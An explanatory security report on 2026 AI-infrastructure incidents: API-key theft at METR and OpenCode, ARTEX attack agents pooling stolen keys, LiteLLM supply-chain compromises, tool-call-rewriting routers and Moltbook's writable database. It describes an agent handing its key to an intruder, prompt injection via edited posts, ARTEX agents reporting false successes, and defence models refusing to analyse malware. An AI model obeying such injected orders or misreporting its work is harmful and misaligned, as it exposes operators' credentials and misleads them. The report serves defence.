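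## The theft of model API keys from METR, OpenCode and others

Many people who break into servers like Langflow want provider keys so they can run models at the owner's expense or sell access to others, a crime known as LLMjacking. In January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security described an online marketplace that sold unauthorized access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, the marketplace's suppliers scanned the internet for exposed AI services and tested which ones worked before the marketplace offered them on Discord and Telegram.

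Thieves also test stolen keys automatically. In a decoy-key experiment described by ai.rud.is (2026), the thief's software called one of Amazon's smallest and cheapest models within seconds of taking the key, perhaps to check whether it was valid. An owner who learns that a key has leaked should therefore assume someone has already tried it.

### METR's open dashboard

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has published a detailed account of one such theft (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine rented from Amazon and managing them through a web dashboard, which was in effect a small control server. The machine held a key to METR's general account for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the internet, behind a Google login.

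The app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written most of it. A fault in the code silently turned off the login, which left the dashboard open to strangers for several days. Security engineers say that a system "fails open" when a broken check lets everyone in. If the dashboard had failed closed, it would have locked everyone out, including the researcher, who would soon have noticed.

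METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested LLMs or agents, so keeping an address private offers little protection. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that on Amazon's network of decoy servers, the median time between switching on a decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. A home-made dashboard may escape notice for longer than well-known software with published flaws, but several days gave the attacker enough time.

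Once inside, the attacker asked an agent for its provider key, and the agent revealed it. The open dashboard let him instruct the agent as its operator would, and the agent could not tell the difference, so he did not need to hide an instruction in a document, as in an ordinary prompt injection. Training the model to refuse such requests would have been a weak safeguard, since he could have kept rephrasing them. The more basic mistake was letting the agent read the key.

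The attacker also added his own SSH key, a credential for remote login, so repairing the dashboard would not have shut him out. Over three weeks, he used the provider key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR lost no cash because the model developer had given it the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore treats the sum as the credits' commercial value.

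### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

According to METR, heavy use looked normal because its evaluations often consume huge numbers of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill model use. Staff who tested unreleased models were also used to strange error messages, including many false warnings that they had reached a rate limit (a maximum number of requests in a given time), so real warnings caused by the thief would have looked much the same.

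The second reason was that METR's internal usage dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests. Third, METR was not paying for the tokens, so it had no budget that could run out, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

The lack of a bill probably mattered most. In many companies, the person who pays the invoice is the first to notice a stolen key, but with free credits there is no invoice to pay. An operator with a large prepaid allowance could have the same problem.

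METR realised that the extra use did not come from an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It revoked all of the researcher's access, shut down the machine, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings, and METR found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one key.

METR then tightened its rules on putting credentials or data on machines it does not manage, and introduced a formal security review for researchers who want to put an application online. It extended its monitoring, tried to eliminate meaningless alerts, and added spending alerts to keys "where possible", which suggests that some keys still have none. After a second incident in May, when its public transcript viewer left some unpublished data accessible, it also hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner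 and began monitoring keys for unusual use.

The new rules address how the key got onto the machine. The monitoring would matter more in another theft, because an organisation with many researchers cannot expect them all to follow the rules every time.

### What an alert or a cap would have saved

A loss of $600,000 over 21 days averages about $28,600 a day, which is not extraordinary. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day with the models of that time. The table compares METR's loss with what it would have been under other arrangements, assuming the thief used the key at a constant rate.

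| Arrangement | Length of theft | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| No alert and no cap, as at METR | 21 days | $600,000 |
| An alert after one day, and METR revokes the key at once | 1 day | $28,600 |
| The same alert, but with usage figures that arrive a day late | 2 days | $57,100 |
| A cap of $2,000 a day, and nobody notices | 21 days | $42,000 |
| A cap of $2,000 a day and an alert after one day | 1 day | $2,000 |

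Either measure alone would have prevented more than 90% of the loss. The alert saves more than the cap if the theft would otherwise last over two weeks, but the cap works even if nobody is paying attention, while the alert requires somebody to read it and act. METR's staff had already learned to disregard odd messages.

A $2,000 daily cap would also have locked out METR's own researchers. At the average rate, the thief would have reached it in about an hour and 40 minutes, and the key would have stopped working for the rest of the day. The researchers might have investigated, or they might have taken it for another false rate-limit error. METR also runs evaluations that may legitimately cost more than $2,000 a day, so a cap that low would only have been practical on a separate key for the dashboard.

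For a swarm, a separate limit for each worker is better still. If the company with 20 workers gives each one its own key with a cap of $100 a day, it can still spend $2,000 a day. But a thief who copies one key can spend at most $2,100 in three weeks, and the other 19 workers can carry on when that key reaches its daily cap.

The delay in the third row is realistic. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes how attackers extracted a three-person agency's Amazon access keys and used them to run Claude models, leaving the agency with a $14,000 bill for a single day. Practitioners warn that cloud billing data arrives about a day late, and by then the agency had lost the money.

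Counting requests on the control server avoids the delay for the operator's own agents, including one stuck in an endless loop. It doesn't detect a thief with a copied key, who calls the provider directly. To detect the thief, the operator can compare the provider's usage figures with the control server's log. Any use that appears only in the provider's figures comes from somewhere else. This comparison would have helped METR even though its normal use was large and irregular, provided that it had logged its researchers' calls.

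### OpenCode's central key store

In October 2026, thieves stole model API keys from OpenCode Console, the online team service for the open-source coding agent OpenCode. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Console stores the provider keys for each team's workspace and uses them to send requests to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was designed partly to let team members use the models without seeing the keys.

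Under that arrangement, engineers never see the keys, so they cannot take them when they leave the team, and agents on their laptops cannot reveal them. But Console also held many customers' keys together, so one break-in could expose them all.

On the night of 16 October, intruders got into what OpenCode called a legacy system that it was shutting down. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* points out that OpenCode did not say how many accounts or keys this meant. The number of victims can't be calculated from the roughly 13 million monthly users the chief executive claimed in July, because that figure covers all of OpenCode, not just Console.

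Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, adds that OpenCode had not explained how the intruders got in or how it had stored the keys. The public therefore does not know which check was missing, but leaving working keys on a system that was being retired was clearly a mistake. Operators should remove and replace the keys on an old system before they stop paying attention to it, because it is as valuable to a thief as the new one.

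Users soon saw charges from the stolen keys. Clubic collected reports of about $450 at OpenAI and Anthropic, more than $700 at OpenAI, and $1,700 in a third case. These are users' own statements, so they show that somebody used the keys but give little indication of the total charges. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* reports that Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and that OpenAI returned the credits its customers had lost.

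Some victims noticed the theft much faster than METR did. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, quotes a developer whose spending alerts from all three providers went off before he went to bed. A private customer who normally spends little can set a low alert threshold, and several alerts at once are hard to mistake for ordinary use. The alerts only help, though, if the customer revokes the key promptly.

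OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on a large number of another model's answers, and stolen keys could supply those answers to people who cannot buy access themselves. But OpenCode did not explain the link, and sceptics replied that this was an ordinary breach and that nobody had shown what the thieves used the keys for. The sceptics have the better case so far. The owner of a stolen key would respond the same way in either case.

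The owner has to disable a stolen key at the provider. Clubic notes that deleting a key from Console does not disable it, so a thief with a copy can keep using it. Even deletion at the provider may take time to work. According to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*, the security company Aikido reported that deleted Google keys stayed live for up to 23 minutes. At METR's average rate, those minutes would cost about $460, which is tolerable, but the losses could keep growing if the owner never contacts the provider.

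Safeguard, another security company, advised OpenCode's users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, and then to test that the old ones no longer work. Creating the new keys first keeps a swarm running, but the thief can use the old ones until they are revoked, at nearly $1,200 an hour if he spends as fast as METR's thief did. When there are signs of misuse, it seems better to revoke the key at once and let the agents stop.

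OpenCode's co-founder Dax Raad said that the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours, and that some of the AI models his team used for defence refused to analyse malicious code. OpenAI later gave the team access to a programme whose models refuse less often. An operator who plans to use agents in emergencies should find out beforehand which requests their models will refuse.

### The ARTEX agents that stole keys to keep running

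Attackers also run swarms, and their agents need provider keys too. ARTEX is an open-source system for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands that specialised agents carry out. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it calls outside providers' models. Its developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of criminal use, but copies still circulate.

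On 13 November, Amazon reported that attackers had used ARTEX to steal model keys on a large scale. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes how a planning agent divided the job among worker agents. The workers looked for publicly accessible AI applications, extracted the keys stored there, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to make the model calls they needed to find more keys.

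Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the human operators told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. The agents also favoured gateways, because one may hold keys for several providers. Their targets included the gateway LiteLLM, for which other attackers had published malicious releases, and agent-building tools such as Dify and Langflow.

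Most of the weaknesses the agents looked for were familiar: default administrator passwords, half-finished installations, exposed configuration files and published flaws. One of the published flaws was CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow, which attackers were already exploiting in May 2025. The agents also searched for keys that developers had left in public code repositories. An attacker could have done all this by hand, but agents make it practical to examine many small targets that would not have been worth a person's time.

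Amazon learned of the campaign because the agents sent requests to its decoy servers, which imitated popular services for reaching language models. Moses, in his account for Amazon, writes that from 3 October to 5 November the decoys captured requests that included the agents' "operating memory". A model generally keeps nothing between calls, so an agent has to send its instructions, notes and earlier results with each request. The ARTEX agents presumably mistook the decoys for working model services and sent them everything they would have sent to a real one.

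The same thing could happen to a law-abiding operator. If an attacker changes the address where the company's 20 workers send their model calls, he receives their prompts, the code they are reading and any passwords in it. He can also write the answers, and so decide what the workers do next. The address therefore deserves the same protection as the API key, and a worker should not be able to change it.

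The captured records give an unusually direct view of how such attackers work, but they are poor evidence of how much the attackers achieved. Amazon could not verify the results that agents claimed on systems outside its monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. The records name hundreds of targets, but Amazon stressed that not all of them had necessarily been breached. Check Point researchers studied other ARTEX installations and found that the agents still fail and report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

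Amazon had only moderate confidence that the software was ARTEX and that the people behind it were several groups linked to China. It based the second judgement on the simplified Chinese in the prompts, time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools.

Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Stolen keys plausibly covered much of the cost, since Check Point found that large attacks with ARTEX cost a few hundred dollars. The $1,700 that one OpenCode user lost could have paid for several. But "self-sustaining" describes how the attackers organised the campaign, and only their financial records would show whether the keys covered all their costs. The FBI found that ARTEX installations mostly use cheap Chinese models, which the attackers could not pay for directly with a stolen OpenAI key.

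### Four defences against the same thefts

A spending cap would have helped METR most. A cap of $2,000 a day would not have helped OpenCode's users, since all three losses that Clubic reports were smaller than that. A cap has to be close to what the owner normally spends. Against ARTEX, caps protect each owner but do much less to limit the attackers' total usage, because the attackers pool their keys. A pool of 100 keys, each capped at $50 a day, would still provide $5,000 of usage a day.

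Short-lived credentials make a copied key worthless once it expires. If METR's key had expired after an hour, a single copy would have been worth about $1,200 at the average rate. But the attacker could log in to the machine, so he could have fetched each new key as it arrived until METR shut the machine down. Short lifetimes would have helped OpenCode only if the old system was no longer receiving new keys. Expiry would also shrink ARTEX's pool of keys, and the agents would have to keep searching to refill it.

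A stolen credential that expires after an hour still gives an autonomous agent enough time to do damage. Infobae reports that Amazon recorded an intrusion on a decoy and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to such an agent. The attacker tried out stolen cloud credentials in under ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in less than 13 minutes. In experiments covered by *AWS Security Digest #260*, it took about a minute to get from a leaked Amazon key to the private files it led to.

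What the thief can do in that time depends on the credential's scope, meaning the models, data and functions it can reach. METR handled this well by keeping keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, away from staff who do not need them. The researcher had none of these keys, so the theft exposed no secrets that METR knows of. It still cost a lot in credits, because the key was meant for running public models and its narrow scope did not limit spending on them.

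Many operators may not know everything their API keys give access to. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* reports a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace on Anthropic's Claude platform. A standard API key gave access to the models, a file storage service, and stored text that agents use as memory between sessions. Credentials issued through OAuth, a system that gives a program a limited token after its user logs in, did not give access to the memory.

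Darktrace tested only this platform, found no vulnerability in it and had seen no criminal use of the technique. Still, its finding means that a stolen key can cause more than financial harm. Where agents store their memory with the provider, a thief might be able to read or alter message data. The owners of the keys stolen from OpenCode should have checked their bills and also what those keys gave access to. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette advises using OAuth where possible, and otherwise using short-lived keys with narrow permissions. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* goes further and proposes limiting each token to a single task.

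Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, investigated an attack that used a token for an entire account. According to Columbus Post, the attackers obtained the token using ARTEX and similar tools. It had no rate limit and worked from any network address, and they made about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour. Cloudflare did not confirm that any of the requests succeeded. A rate limit or an address restriction would have made the attempt harder.

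The fourth defence is to never show agents the real key. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes a design in which the agent receives a fake Amazon key. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, checks each request, signs it with the real key and logs it. If the agent reveals its fake key, that key is useless anywhere else.

At METR, a proxy holding the real key would have kept the attacker from getting it by asking the agent. He could still have used the agents to run models, but those requests would have passed through the proxy, where METR could have counted and capped them. The proxy would have had to run on a separate machine, because the attacker had a remote login to the researcher's and might have used it to find the key.

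OpenCode already had the essential part of this defence, since Console hid the keys from its users, but the thieves took them from Console's own store. ARTEX's operators preferred gateways for the same reason. Hiding keys from agents is still right, because agents read text from strangers and a proxy doesn't have to. But the proxy or gateway then becomes the most valuable target in the system, so its keys need their own caps at the provider. Where the provider allows it, the operator should also restrict each key to the gateway's address. A thief who copies the keys then can't use them from his own computer, though he could still send requests through the gateway while he controls it.

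## The compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway to many models

A gateway gives agents a single address for models from many companies. It receives an agent's request, chooses a provider, adds the provider key, converts the request to that provider's format and passes back the answer. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway. LiteLLM can run as a shared server or as a library inside another program. The company that makes it is also called LiteLLM.

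Operators install gateways partly because providers fail. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes how a gateway switches to a second provider when the first returns errors, so the agents don't each have to handle the failure. A gateway also lets a company limit spending and record use in one place. The company with 20 workers could move all of them to another model by changing one routing rule.

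To do this, the gateway has to hold a key for every provider, store the routing rules and handle every prompt and answer. LiteLLM advertises "one control plane" for access, credentials, spending and audit data. Its logs can be sensitive too. In March 2026, LiteLLM found a bug that could copy API keys in plain text into spending and performance records, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

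### A security scanner that stole publishing passwords

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that victims install from a source they trust. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that developers use to check their code for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers redirected Trivy's users to a malicious release that stole credentials, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) attributes both attacks to a group called TeamPCP.

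LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three mistakes that allowed the compromised scanner to compromise the gateway. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent passwords for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read all of these passwords, though it didn't need any of them. Dholakia and Jaff present this account as their understanding, not as proven fact.

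On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index where Python programmers download packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The attackers bypassed the normal release process, so the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the gateway component. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if nobody uses LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables (settings that often hold provider keys), SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

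ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware tried to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster and could install a backdoor that fetched further programs. Deleting LiteLLM would not have removed that backdoor.

### A crash, a disputed timetable and 2,488 domains

According to *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch found the malware while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. The plugin depended on LiteLLM and installed it automatically. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again and started another, until his computer ran out of memory.

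Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that without this bug the attackers would still be stealing secrets. The bug certainly helped expose the attack, but the claim is probably overstated, because security companies scan new packages and would have had further chances to notice. The attackers did try to slow the response. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026) reports that they flooded the public discussion with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it.

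Sources conflict on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 puts McMahon's discovery at 11:48, half an hour after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC may be affected, and that longer period is the safer one for operators to use.

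The number of victims is also uncertain. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) suggests that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the malware in 40 minutes. ITPro reports 95 million downloads a month, which averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes across all versions, so the estimate seems too high unless the malicious releases stayed up for longer.

Better evidence appeared in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, found a similar number. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that attackers entered that company's systems, since one developer's laptop may hold credentials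 for several organisations. One company, Mercor, said that it had suffered a cyberattack tied to the compromise, according to a TechCrunch report mentioned in CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026).

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

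### Why a login on the control server gives no protection

In the March compromise of LiteLLM, operators or their scripts downloaded and installed the malicious code, which then ran with the privileges of whatever program had started Python. The attackers sent LiteLLM's users no request, whereas most of the attacks on Paperclip and Langflow depended on a request that the server should have refused.

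If the example company had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on its control server, the malware could have read the provider key and the agent credentials from inside. Even a perfect login page would not have stopped it, because code already running on the server doesn't need to log in. A firewall against incoming connections would not have helped either, because the malware only needed to send data out, and companies usually restrict outgoing connections less.

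### The October release that began with an agent platform

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. It moved testing and publishing into separate repositories, stopped using permanent passwords to publish on PyPI and began signing its server images, the ready-made packages operators use to start a gateway. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published another malicious version, 1.107.0, through the new pipeline.

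The attacker got in through a control server. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company ran an experimental platform for coding agents that proposed changes to its repositories. On 27 May, someone accidentally published the platform's master key on GitHub. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to get in.

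The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit proposals. This required few permissions, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. It also bypassed the second login step that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes. The attacker used it to run build jobs that extracted more credentials, including two engineers' tokens.

He first tried to redirect the release process to his own repository through an ordinary proposal, but could not get the required approval. He then used the owner's token to switch the protection off. Publishing normally required approval from a special account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office. But that week the company had relaxed the rule to release bug fixes faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, so he used one to start the release and the other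 to approve it.

Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let him remove the rule anyway. The second approval was therefore weaker than it looked even before LiteLLM relaxed it. Approval by two people protects a system only if no single credential can change the approval rule and the server can distinguish two people from one person with two tokens.

The malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that security companies spotted it within six minutes, but Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM learned of it more than an hour later, shortly before 13:00 UTC. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to. The malware also tried to copy the credentials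 stored in the databases of LiteLLM gateways. When Martin wrote, five days after the release, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### A gateway used to mine cryptocurrency

The intruder in another case had much smaller ambitions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, Darktrace saw a rented Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency. The machine had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides access to AI models. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) adds that the machine had downloaded a common mining program and repeatedly contacted known mining servers.

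Mining takes processor time, which any rented machine can supply, so the intruder may not have known or cared that the machine was a gateway. The owner was perhaps lucky, because a more curious intruder could have used it to run models at the owner's expense.

Expert Insights describes the server as exposed, which makes authentication especially important. Shriki's scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Hundreds also had a flaw that let a caller open a session through one route with any token.

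Requiring a login does not stop legitimate users from attacking the gateway, either. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code on the server. The server checked who the user was but not which parts of their own account they could edit. According to Penligent, Obsidian warned that such an attack could reveal the master key, the provider keys, and prompts and responses.

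### Third-party routers that rewrite answers

Some developers send their requests through a third-party router, a gateway that a stranger runs. The operator already receives their traffic, so he does not need to break into anything to get it.

Encryption stops eavesdroppers on the network, but it does not hide the content from whoever controls the router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the model provider, so it handles everything that passes between them as plain text. A company's own gateway works the same way, which is why malware inside it can read the message data.

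A malicious router can therefore collect whatever the agents send, as Amazon's decoy servers did with the ARTEX agents. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), it can also change a tool call, the part of a model's answer that specifies an action for the agent to take. Suppose a worker at the example company asks a model how to install the new logging library. The model names the right package, but the router substitutes the attacker's package, and the worker installs it.

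This differs from prompt injection because the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. Even if the model resisted every malicious instruction and answered correctly, the router would replace its answer. The worker cannot detect the change, and the control server would log the request for the attacker's package as coming from the model. The danger is greatest when agents run with the most autonomy, because no person checks the action first.

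Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, measured how often this happens. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that, of the 428 routers they tested, nine (2%) inserted malicious tool calls, two adapted their behaviour to avoid detection, and 18 (4%) misused credentials that passed through them.

The figures are probably too low for the routers in the sample. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a router can wait for a particular tool, keyword or number of requests before it changes anything, so a tester who sends a limited number of requests may see only unaltered answers. The results are also weak evidence about a gateway that a company runs for itself. But even 2% is high for an intermediary that can choose what 20 workers execute, and an operator has no good way to tell which routers are in that 2%.

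### Pinned versions and signatures

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, so that new releases are not installed automatically. LiteLLM's official server image pinned its packages, which protected customers who ran it from the March compromise.

A waiting period for new releases has a similar effect. Both attacks on PyPI ended within hours, so an operator who installed only releases at least three days old would have avoided all three bad versions. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages that LiteLLM itself uses.

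But old versions also have flaws. In March, LiteLLM recommended pinning version 1.82.6 or earlier. Version 1.82.6 turned out to contain CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks API keys, which let attackers insert their own database commands. Penligent reports that Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's public database. LiteLLM's *July Townhall Updates* told users that "staying current is the whole defense", and the *August Townhall Updates* counted 79 security fixes in a month.

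Neither rule is safe by itself. An operator could delay ordinary releases by several days but install a security fix as soon as someone confirms it is genuine. This takes more work than an automatic rule, because an attacker could also label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

A signature helps with that check only by showing that a release came from the publisher's pipeline. The attackers bypassed the pipeline in March, so signatures would have exposed their packages if LiteLLM had already been signing its releases. In October, the pipeline signed the malware, so a user who checked the signature on the server image would have found it valid.

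A comparison with the official source code on GitHub would have caught both attacks, because that code was clean each time. The October attack also left a simpler clue. Help Net Security reports that the build record for the server image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that is not in the real name, "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the hyphen, but an automated comparison of the names would detect it. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a stored key to steal. Someone who controls the pipeline could presumably still obtain a signature.

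### Isolated gateways

An operator can run the gateway on a separate machine that holds no source code, no developer's SSH keys and no broad cloud permissions, which leaves much less for malware in the gateway to steal. Allowing the machine to connect only to the model providers and a few other approved addresses also makes it harder for the malware to send out stolen data. That restriction would have blocked the upload address used in March, and probably the mining servers used in June.

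Isolation cannot protect the provider keys and message data that the gateway needs. It also protects only the machine that the operator isolates. McMahon's plugin installed LiteLLM on an ordinary computer, not a gateway, so developers' laptops and build machines need pinned packages too. Isolation also doesn't protect against a third-party router, which runs on someone else's machine.

### Signed answers and sealed routers

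A provider could sign each answer so that the agent can detect any change made on the way, including an altered tool call. The signature would have to cover the request as well as the answer. Otherwise, a router could change the request and return the provider's genuine answer to the changed version. However, gateways like LiteLLM convert answers from one provider's format to another's, and any conversion breaks a signature over the original text. The agent would need to receive the original answer and check its signature before using the converted copy.

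A signed answer remains readable, so the router could still collect prompts and credentials. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Before sending anything, the agent would check a measurement of the router's code to confirm that it was the published version. The router's operator could then neither read nor change the traffic.

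The proposal requires users to trust the processor and the published code instead of the router's operator. It would do little against an attack like the one in October if users accepted the poisoned release as the published version. The proposal reduces that risk by keeping the trusted code small and letting outsiders rebuild it and compare the result.

### Replacing the keys

Key rotation means replacing credentials and disabling the old ones. LiteLLM's unrevoked master key shows why rotation should happen on a schedule. If the platform had replaced the key automatically every 90 days, the copy published in May would have been useless by October, even though nobody had remembered to revoke it.

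After an infection, an operator should disable the old keys at once, rebuild the machine, and only then install new keys. The October malware ran whenever Python started, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* warns that even using Python's own package tool to look for the malware would launch it again. If the operator installed new keys before rebuilding the machine, the thief would get those too.

Replacing keys on a schedule would not have protected the October victims, because the thief was testing their logins within hours. It also does not help against a malicious router, which receives any new key the customer sends through it. Replacing keys cannot undo the theft of prompts, code and transcripts.

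## Messages and prompts exposed at Moltbook, McKinsey and METR

A company has to protect its agents' stored messages from unauthorised changes (integrity) as well as unauthorised reading (confidentiality), because agents act on what they read. Three incidents in the first half of 2026 exposed stored text to outsiders. Visitors to Moltbook could also rewrite the text, McKinsey's case is disputed, and METR's query tool allowed only reading.

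### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and send each other private messages. It attracted wide attention in late January 2026. Its founder said he had vibe-coded the whole site.

According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. The code that every visitor's browser downloads contained a key to the database. Exposing this key is normal with Supabase, where it only identifies the project, but it is safe only if the developer sets up row-level security rules. These rules determine which records each caller may read or change. Moltbook had none, so anyone who copied the key from the website could read and write every table.

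Wiz found about 4.75 million exposed records. They included 1.5 million tokens, each giving full control of one agent's Moltbook account, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Moltbook stored the conversations unencrypted, and some contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys. Wiz also reports 35,000 exposed email addresses. It describes one table covering over 17,000 account owners and another with 29,631 addresses of people waiting for a new product. These add up to more than 35,000, possibly because some people appeared in both tables.

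404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes how an attacker could have posted on Moltbook under any agent's name, even without write access to the database, by reading the agent's token and logging in with it. The tokens gave control of the accounts but not of the programs that owners ran on their own machines. To influence those programs, an attacker would have had to get them to read something he had written.

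Wiz reported the flaw on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs over the next three hours. The first two blocked access to the agents' tokens and private messages. Wiz discovered that anyone could still edit the public posts, and demonstrated it by changing one to a harmless test message. Moltbook blocked public editing 13 minutes later. Wiz would have missed this problem if it had checked only whether the secret tables were unreadable, because the posts were never secret.

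### Why changing a message amounts to giving an order

When an agent opens a Moltbook post, the text enters its model's prompt, so an instruction an attacker has added to the post is a prompt injection. The agent may carry it out with whatever tools its owner has provided, even though nobody has broken into the owner's computer.

Wiz did not test how many agents would obey an instruction in a post, but an attacker wouldn't need many. If 10,000 agents read a popular post and 1% followed its instruction, 100 agents would be working for the attacker.

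Write access to Moltbook's database gave an attacker more reach and credibility than registering an agent and posting malicious text, which anyone could do. An edited post keeps its existing readers and its author's reputation, both of which a new account lacks, and an attacker can edit thousands of posts at once.

Write access is even more dangerous on a control server. A worker agent's developers may have trained it to ignore instructions in a web page, but it is supposed to obey the orchestrator's messages. An attacker who can read the stored tasks of the company that is replacing its logging library learns which library the company has chosen. If he can also edit the tasks, he can substitute his own package, as a malicious router could, and 20 workers will install it because the altered task arrives where a genuine one would.

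Rewriting is also hard to undo because editing a message, unlike copying it, may destroy the only accurate version. Wiz notes that the flaw calls into question the integrity of all Moltbook's posts, votes and reputation scores from that period. Unless Moltbook had kept earlier copies, it could not have told which posts other visitors had changed.

### What an outsider could reach in McKinsey's Lilli

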